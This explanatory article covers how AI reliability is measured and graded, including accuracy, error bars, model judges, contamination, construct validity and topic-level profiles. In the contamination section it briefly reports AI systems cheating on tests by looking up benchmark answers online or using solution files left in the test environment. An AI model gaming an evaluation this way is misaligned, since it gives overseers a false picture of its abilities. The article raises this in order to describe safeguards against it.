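# How the reliability of AI systems is measured, graded and certified

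## What does it mean to call an AI system reliable?

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how consistently it does its job when someone repeats a request, rewords it or works under different conditions, and how well people can foresee where it will fail. Engineers have measured the reliability of aircraft, reactors and software for decades, but the practice is new for AI. People now act on the work of chatbots, coding assistants and programs that read medical scans, and most of these people cannot check every answer. They depend on somebody else's assessment, such as a test score, a grade, an auditor's opinion or a certificate.

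### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of test questions or tasks that a system gets right. A system that answers 180 of 200 questions correctly has an accuracy of 90% on that test. Most published results about AI are accuracy figures, which leave out a lot of information about the system.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as changing a booking or editing a file. Two agents could both have 60% accuracy, even if one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. An operator can learn which tasks the first agent fails and keep those away from it, but can't safely give the second agent any task. Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. In another of the paper's examples,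 two agents manage files with 80% accuracy, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

The paper therefore treats reliability as a separate property with four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety). Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers cannot simply raise accuracy and let reliability follow, because current agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks. They accept that a system that is always right would also be perfectly consistent and predictable. In a shorter essay of the same title, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that for unattended, high-stakes work, reliability would stop mattering separately somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, or between one failure in a thousand tasks and one in a hundred thousand.

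Engineers define reliability more strictly. The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses a definition from an international standard, which says reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can specify every term for a pump, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can yet do so for an AI agent. It is unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. The demands on it are open-ended, since it may meet web pages and instructions that no designer listed. Its operating conditions also change as the surrounding software and data change. Rabanser and colleagues offer their own measures as a working substitute until the terms can be specified for agents.

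As in the engineering definition, the reliability of an AI system is always relative to a use. A system's intended use is the task, users and setting for which someone offers and assesses it. A chatbot that is reliable for summarising meeting notes may be very unreliable for questions about drug doses, so the statement "this system is reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies the use.

### The model and the product

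It also leaves open what the speaker means by "this system". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with an architecture (the structure that calculates with them). An AI system, or product, is the model plus at least an interface, and often standing instructions from the developer, a search function, tools, and safeguards that block some requests and answers. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, in *AI Act Documents*, makes much the same distinction, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

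Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that many were ambiguous about the boundary between a model and a system. That boundary matters when a court or regulator has to decide who is responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat for producing obscene material, holding that the parts they had added, not the underlying model, had elicited it.

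A product can get worse while its model stays the same. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that the quality of its work had dropped. The complaints were justified, but the software developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, noted that the problems came from three separate faults in the software around the models, not from the models themselves. One bug kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that a user had left idle and then resumed, which made the tool seem forgetful. Another fault was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April after finding that, combined with other instruction changes, it hurt coding quality across three models. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

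A tester can examine either the model alone or the whole product built around it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company connects it to its own documents, filters and longer conversations. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) likewise calls for shifting attention from the safety of models to the reliability of whole applications. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, also favours testing the whole system, but concedes that if a tester wants to know what a system remembers about history and leaves its web search on, the test measures searching instead. This is a problem for someone comparing models, but hardly for someone deciding whether to rely on a product, since the product will have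 search on in use too.

### What goes into a test result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this an "evaluation" and notes that others prefer "benchmark". One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The agent talks with customers and changes database records to issue refunds or alter bookings.

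To mark such a test, the tester needs a reference answer for each task. The test treats this answer as correct, but it may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including faulty answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that handles a faulty task properly can lose the mark. The standard definition of accuracy that NIST quotes allows for wrong reference answers, because it includes closeness to true values "or the values accepted as being true".

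An aggregate score is one number that combines a system's results across many questions, topics or benchmarks. A topic profile lists those results separately for each topic or type of task.

An AI system abstains when it declines to answer instead of guessing, and its measured accuracy depends on how the tester counts abstentions. Suppose system A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 75 right, while system B answers 80, gets 70 right and declines the other 20. If the tester counts all 100 questions, A has the higher accuracy, 75% against 70%, though it gave 25 wrong answers and B gave 10. If the tester counts only the questions each system attempted, B has the higher accuracy, 87.5% against 75%. Either rule is defensible, but an accuracy figure is nearly useless unless the tester states which rule was used.

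A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a system presents as fact. Singapore AISI's examples are a general-purpose model inventing a historical event and a customer-service chatbot inventing a refund policy. Rabanser and colleagues recount a real case similar to the second, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages. Hallucination rates depend heavily on what testers count. If one of the ten statements in an answer is false, the rate is 10% when they count statements and 100% when they count answers.

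### When the two kinds of error differ

Many professional tools answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or a contract contains a risky clause. Such a tool can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm, and accuracy counts both kinds of error together. Suppose a system reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show a fracture.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
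| System flags the X-ray | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| System clears the X-ray | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a fracture whom the system correctly identifies, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that cleared every X-ray would have an accuracy of 95%, because 950 of the patients have no fracture, even though its sensitivity would be zero.

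Accuracy here is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common fractures are. At a clinic where half the X-rays show a fracture, the tool would have an accuracy of 85% with the same sensitivity and specificity. The chance that a flag is right (the tool's precision) would change far more, from about 30% to about 89%. Which error matters more depends on the user. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring software. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, which requires high sensitivity, while another may care most about filtering out unqualified ones, which requires high precision.

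### Two systems that both score 90%

The same effect appears when a benchmark averages over topics. Suppose two systems take a benchmark that covers ten topics and weights them equally.

| | Topics 1 to 9 | Topic 10 | Aggregate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 90% on each | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 100% on each | 0% | 90% |

If a user asks 20 questions of the kind in the benchmark, all on topic 10, System A will get about 18 right and System B will get none right. Both systems have the same score, which for this user is accurate for System A but far too high for System B. For a user who never asks about topic 10, System B makes no mistakes and System A gets one in ten questions wrong.

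For users in between, let *q* be the percentage of their questions that fall in topic 10. System A's accuracy is 90% whatever *q* is, while System B's is (100 − *q*)%. The two are equal only when *q* is 10, the weight the benchmark gave the topic. System B's aggregate score is therefore a good forecast only for people whose questions include topic 10 as often as the benchmark does.

System B may be the safer choice for a user who has seen the topic profile, because that user can send every topic-10 question to a human expert. Out of 100 questions spread evenly over the topics, System B then gives 90 right answers and no wrong ones, and the expert handles the other ten. System A gives 90 right answers and ten wrong ones scattered among them, and without some other warning sign the user would have to check all 100 to find the errors. System B is therefore the more reliable of the two in how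 foreseeable its failures are. This advantage depends on the user having seen the profile, not just the 90% score, and being able to tell which topic a question belongs to.

Whether anyone should rely on a single figure is disputed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that one performance number is not enough, and that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work that a person reviews but not for running unattended. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes that each organisation customise its assessments, because requirements vary so much between uses. But buyers have to compare products, and Singapore AISI lists comparing such tailored results as an open problem. Even Rabanser and colleagues, who object to reliance on average success rates, compute an overall reliability score so that people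 can compare agents. They exclude safety from the score because they fear an average would hide rare disasters, and they advise users to look at the separate measures as well.

### Scores, grades, audit opinions and certificates

People choosing a product may meet four kinds of statement about it, each with a different claim behind it.

- With a score, the tester claims that the system achieved a stated result on a particular test.
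- With a grade, such as "Good" or "Level 3", the grader claims that the evidence falls within a band whose cut-offs somebody has chosen.
- With an audit opinion, an examiner other than the developer claims to have examined the system, or the organisation behind it, and to have reached a conclusion against stated criteria.
- With a certificate, the issuer formally states that a system or an organisation meets a named standard.

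System B could have all four, each accurate, even though it gets every question on topic 10 wrong. Its score is 90%. A grader whose cut-off for "Good" is 85% would give it that grade. An auditor could examine the test records and correctly conclude that the developer had calculated the score properly. A certification body could confirm that the developer manages its testing as a named standard requires.

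## How is an accuracy score produced, and how far can it be trusted?

To produce an accuracy score, a tester chooses questions, runs the system on them, marks the answers and averages the marks. For example, people wrote the word problems in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics. A program checks whether the system's final number matches the reference answer, and the score is the share of matches. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes testing in general as selection, scoring and aggregation. Ordinary accuracy is the simplest version, in which the tester uses every question, gives each answer 1 or 0 and takes the mean.

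The tester's choices can change the score even when the system stays the same. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier set of instructions for those exams included a sample answer to show the format, and that models leaned towards giving that answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different abilities, and advises testers to record which host they used.

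If a tester tries ten sets of instructions and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. The Network therefore advises testers to tune their instructions on one set of questions and report results on another. It calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

### Marking by rule, by expert and by model

The easiest way to mark answers is exact match, where a program gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least some questions and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact match always gives the same answer the same mark, but it can mark "one half" wrong when the reference answer is "0.5", and it only works for questions with short, fixed answers.

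Experts can mark longer answers against a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. This is slow and expensive, and only 13.0% of the benchmarks used any human ratings. Slightly more (17.1%) used a model judge, a language model that marks another system's answers.

Lasik and colleagues measured how well a model judge agrees with doctors. They turned multiple-choice questions from Polish medical exams into open-ended ones and collected answers from four fairly small language models. Six medical experts, who could see the reference answers, each marked 200 answers as correct or incorrect. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers too. The researchers removed invalid questions, control items and the marks of one expert whose marking differed from the other experts', which left 743 marks to compare. They report the totals and a kappa of 0.649, and the other figures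 in this table are derived from those.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert passes | 187 | 33 | 220 |
| Expert fails | 83 | 440 | 523 |
| Total | 270 | 473 | 743 |

The judge and the experts agreed on 627 of the 743 answers, or 84%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both failed most answers. If each had handed out the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

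kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.844 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or 0.649, so the judge achieved about 65% of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa doesn't show which way the disagreements go. Direction matters for an accuracy score because equal numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out in the average. The judge passed 83 answers that the experts failed and failed only 33 that the experts passed, so the four models' combined accuracy was 36% by the judge's grades and 30% by the experts'.

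A senior physician who reviewed 74 of the disagreements found that the judge tended to reward overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response. The experts also penalised problems such as invented medical terms. Some of this pattern may be specific to small models writing poor Polish.

Lasik and colleagues call their kappa "substantial", a label from a commonly used scale. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that the scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority here. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, when the marking decides whether a system is deployed or complies with regulation. That threshold is also a convention, but it at least rises with the stakes. Of the 55 papers on testing AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement,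 so readers have no figure to compare with the threshold.

Agreement also varies with the judge and the criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three model judges' ratings with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappas were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

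A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), each of four judges gave similar ratings across five runs (agreement of 0.92 to 0.98). But when the researchers compared one judge's ratings with clinicians' ratings, the most common disagreement was over conversations that the clinicians rated as best practice and the judge rated as having high potential for harm.

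Testers usually have people mark a representative sample of the answers as well, so that they can estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. If the judge's score on the sample is 7 points higher than the people's, the testers subtract 7 points from the judge's score on the full test. The corrected score is only as certain as the estimate of the bias, so a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

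### How much is luck?

Even with perfect marking, the score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The system has some true accuracy on the whole pool, and its score is an estimate of that. If it gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between the estimate and the true value, is

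standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For a system that scores 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.95 points and the margin is about 1.9 points. With the same score on 50 questions, the margin is 8.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Scores for single topics are therefore much less certain than the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has 20 topics with 50 questions each, and a system's true accuracy is exactly 90% on every topic. Luck alone will typically put its lowest topic score around 82% and its highest at 96% or 98%. A reader could easily mistake these differences for real strengths and weaknesses.

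The formula breaks down when a system makes few or no errors. If it gets all 50 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be without making a clean run too surprising. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

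(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = −3.0. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty correct answers out of fifty are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tasks without an error. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Very few benchmarks are close to large enough to demonstrate the accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues have in mind for unattended, high-stakes work.

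All of this concerns accuracy on the wider pool of questions, but testers sometimes mean accuracy on the benchmark alone. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, measured across the larger universe of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy has a narrower margin of error because the questions are fixed and only the system's answers can vary by chance. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without good evidence that it is better on similar questions. Buyers will nearly always care about generalized accuracy.

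NIST also demonstrates a statistical model (a generalized linear mixed model) that estimates each system's ability together with each question's difficulty. It often gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions, some of which the tester can check. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. Compared with the logic questions, their results on the table questions varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to the next. Their failures on the table questions were concentrated in particular questions, which the average doesn't show.

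### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often aren't. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. If a system always gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, each passage provides only as much information as a single question.

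Miller's solution is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how much scores within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, results from Anthropic's models had a standard error of 0.44 by the simple formula and 1.34 by the clustered one. With an error three times as large, DROP measures a score only about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would. The clustered error was nearly twice the simple one on MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H.

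Asking each question several times reduces the effect of random variation in the system's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A test that asks 50 questions 20 times each is therefore not equivalent to a test with 1,000 questions. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

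Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical testing pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to a reported margin of 1.9 points, the real margin would be about 3 to 5 points.

### Comparing two systems

Comparing two systems question by question can give a smaller margin of error than comparing their overall scores. Suppose system A scores 90% and system B scores 88% on the same 1,000 questions. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the margin on the 2-point difference is about 2.7 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. Now suppose both were right on 860 questions, both were wrong on 80, only A was right on 40 and only B was right on 20. The 940 questions on which they did equally well don't help show which is better. When we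 calculate the margin from the differences on each question, it falls to about 1.5 points, which is smaller than A's lead.

Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever the data allow it, because it gives more precision without extra testing. The gain depends on how much the two systems tend to miss the same questions. The comparison requires the results for each question, so a buyer who sees only two published percentages can't do it.

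Comparing many systems raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 equally good systems there are 190 pairs, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate will find a "significant" difference in nine or ten of them on average. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that corrects for this across every pair, not just those reported. The same risk arises when someone compares two systems on 20 topics and notices that one wins at tax law, because that difference may be due to chance.

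### Wrong reference answers and contamination

Adding more questions shrinks the standard error, but it doesn't fix mistakes that affect the whole test, such as errors in the reference answers. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and the differences between the best systems may be smaller than the error in the reference answers.

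Test items drawn from professional material can be faulty too. Lasik and colleagues gave 1,200 items to medical experts, who rejected 167 as invalid questions, many of them poor or out of date. Some of these may have become unclear when the researchers removed the answer options. Official sources can also be unreliable, and the official answers to one legal survey were incomplete.

Statistics can help find bad questions. Stronger systems are normally more likely than weaker ones to get a question right. Hofmann and colleagues estimated how sharply each question separates strong systems from weak ones, and found that many of the questions that separated them poorly had wrong reference answers. A person still has to check these questions, because a question can also separate systems poorly when nothing is wrong with it.

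Contamination happens when a model's training data includes the test questions, or something close to them. The model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists contamination among the main reasons benchmark results can differ from real ability. Bean and colleagues think it has probably raised scores on GSM8K, since models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. They add that it is likely even when developers act in good faith, because public benchmarks spread across the internet. A slower version occurs when developers keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark, until their models suit that benchmark in particular.

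A system can also find the answers during the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions systems that look up benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the testing environment. It suggests cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and searching the records of each run for signs of cheating.

The most direct protection is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation. It tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders cannot check secret questions for wrong reference answers.

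### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A score can be precise, correctly marked and free of contamination, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a benchmark of arithmetic puzzles may be a poor test of "reasoning" even if it tests arithmetic well.

The review by Bean and colleagues is the largest study of this problem in language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read these, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

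| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used random sampling for at least some questions | 17.1% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

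The standard errors above assume a random draw from the pool, so the low figure for random sampling affects them too. If a benchmark's questions were chosen because they were easy to obtain, the margin of error describes a pool that nobody has defined. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

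The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. When two reviewers read the same paper, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.524, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. But the gap in statistical testing is so wide that it would remain even if the reviewers had marked many papers incorrectly.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

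- Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Check for contamination and hold some questions back.
- Report uncertainty and justify the number of questions.
- Study the errors that systems make.
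- Argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

The Polish exams show how much the question format alone can affect accuracy. With five options, a system that guesses gets 20% right, and it can also rule out implausible options without knowing the answer. Lasik and colleagues rewrote many of the questions to make guessing and elimination harder. In some, the model had to pick every true statement from a list. In others, they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" or removed the options. The best model's accuracy fell by 28.4 points in English and 31 points in Polish, although the researchers found little evidence of contamination.

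I would not attribute the whole drop to missing medical knowledge, because choosing every true statement with no partial credit is a harder task.

 A patient doesn't arrive with five options attached, however, so the original format was probably too easy a test of clinical ability.

### When the experts disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that a correct mark exists and the tester only has to find it. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages for eight factors, such as empathy and correctness, on a five-point scale. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute training session, and did not know which model had written each answer.

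The raters' agreement was poor. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. The usual minimum for "fair" agreement is 0.40. Disagreement was widest on answers about hallucinations and suicide, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

The psychiatrists' scores differed mostly in one direction, whereas careless errors would go in both. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On the worst factor, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both rules are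 clear, and either psychiatrist could probably apply the other's, but the rubric had not settled which one to use.

For this factor, the evidence points more to an ill-defined target than to bad marking. The average of the two psychiatrists' marks still can't be trusted, because it follows neither psychiatrist's rule. Adding more raters would not help much. By the standard formula, averaging the marks of about 11 psychiatrists would raise the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.80, but the average, though steadier, would still combine marks based on incompatible rules.

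Jafari and colleagues go further and call the disagreement irreducible, but that is hard to establish with three raters and one training session. The intraclass correlation also falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters' scores are close. Experts can agree on related material. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. The Polish medical experts reached 0.921 on their control questions, though this was after the researchers had removed the outlier.

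A tester can fix part of the problem by splitting a vague criterion into points anyone can check, such as whether the answer says it comes from an AI. Someone still has to decide whether omitting that statement is a fault. When psychiatrists disagree about how directive to be with a suicidal person, better wording won't produce a single correct mark, so the tester should report their separate judgements alongside any average.

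### What NIST recommends

NIST has begun to turn these lessons into guidance, releasing a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces it as voluntary advice for the technical staff who test language models. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's comment on NIST's draft discusses many of the draft's practices. NIST tells testers to define what they want to find out before choosing a benchmark, and to document their settings. It also tells them to account for two sources of chance, the variation in the system's answers and the choice of questions. NIST asks them to qualify their claims and to consider publishing results for each question as well as the total, which would let outsiders make paired comparisons.

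The Princeton researchers support most of this but think the draft treats repeated runs too much as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, because a single run cannot show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that builds on the draft. The Network adds that testers should use power analysis, which means calculating beforehand how many questions they need to detect a difference of a given size. For two systems with accuracies near 90%, a tester who doesn't pair the results needs roughly 3,500 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Good testing is expensive, and the Network doesn't say which practices a tester with little money should put first.

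## How much does accuracy vary from topic to topic?

Accuracy can differ by tens of percentage points between topics on a single test. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, in which the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

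People often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", because AI can do one task but fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, who gave management consultants access to the language model GPT-4. Consultants did better with it on one set of tasks. On another task, which the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were wrong more often than those who worked without it.

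### Factual knowledge in 42 topics

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark to compare what models know about different subjects (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then discards those that are ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

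Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model judge then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main result is an index that runs from −100 to 100:

index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partially correct answers add nothing and subtract nothing. Here are two invented systems:

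| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System C | 40% | 50% | 10% | −10 |
| System D | 30% | 20% | 50% | +10 |

System C has the higher accuracy and the lower index. Jackson and colleagues also publish a hallucination rate, which they define as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right. The rate is 50/60, or 83%, for System C and 20/70, or 29%, for System D.

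The index counts a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right answer does good, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Other users may need a different penalty. If a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm, System C scores higher, at 27.5 to 25. If it does twice as much harm, both systems score below zero, and the user would be better off with neither. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, oddly, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

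Only three models had an index above zero when the benchmark came out in November 2025. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and xAI's Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its answers were wrong and its index was about −10, much like System C's. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but made fewer errors, so it had the highest index, 4.8.

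The leading model varied by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus was first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Someone who chose a model for legal research using only the health results might therefore have picked Grok 4 over Claude 4.1 Opus, which ranked higher in law.

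These rankings compare models within a domain, so they don't show whether any one model is worse at law than at medicine. The published chart scales each model's score in a domain relative to the other models' scores. Even the raw scores would be hard to compare across domains, because the law questions may be more obscure than the health questions.

The scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell as a result. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads this harder version with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. They also imply a hallucination rate of more than 50%, because that 12% is over half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest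 hallucination rates, at 4%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is third at 8%. A low hallucination rate on this definition shows that a model usually declines to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than scores on the private ones, so there is no sign that models have gained from seeing the public questions in training. The original public set averages only about 14 questions per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it to judge single topics or domains.

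All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. The benchmark also tests recall, while many products can look things up, so its results are most useful for predicting how a model will answer from memory.

### Putting a number on unevenness

*AA-Omniscience* shows that rankings change between domains. A buyer may also want to know how much two systems with similar average accuracy can differ within individual domains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with about 839,000 questions in ten languages. A language model labels each question by subject, the skill it requires and whether it concerns a particular culture. Researchers can then calculate the profile gap between two systems, which is the average size of the difference in their accuracy across the categories, regardless of which system is ahead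 in each.

Systems A and B from the earlier example both scored 90%, but their profile gap is 18 points. They differ by 10 points on each of nine topics and by 90 points on the tenth, so the average difference is (9 × 10 + 90)/10 = 18.

Real models differ much less than that. BenchHub tested 15 openly available models on about 33,000 English questions and compared pairs whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, while the median profile gap was 4.70 points by subject and 5.02 by skill. The largest profile gap by subject was 8.46 points. Even these modest gaps changed some rankings from topic to topic, because many of the models had similar accuracies. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that was better at science was worse at art and sports.

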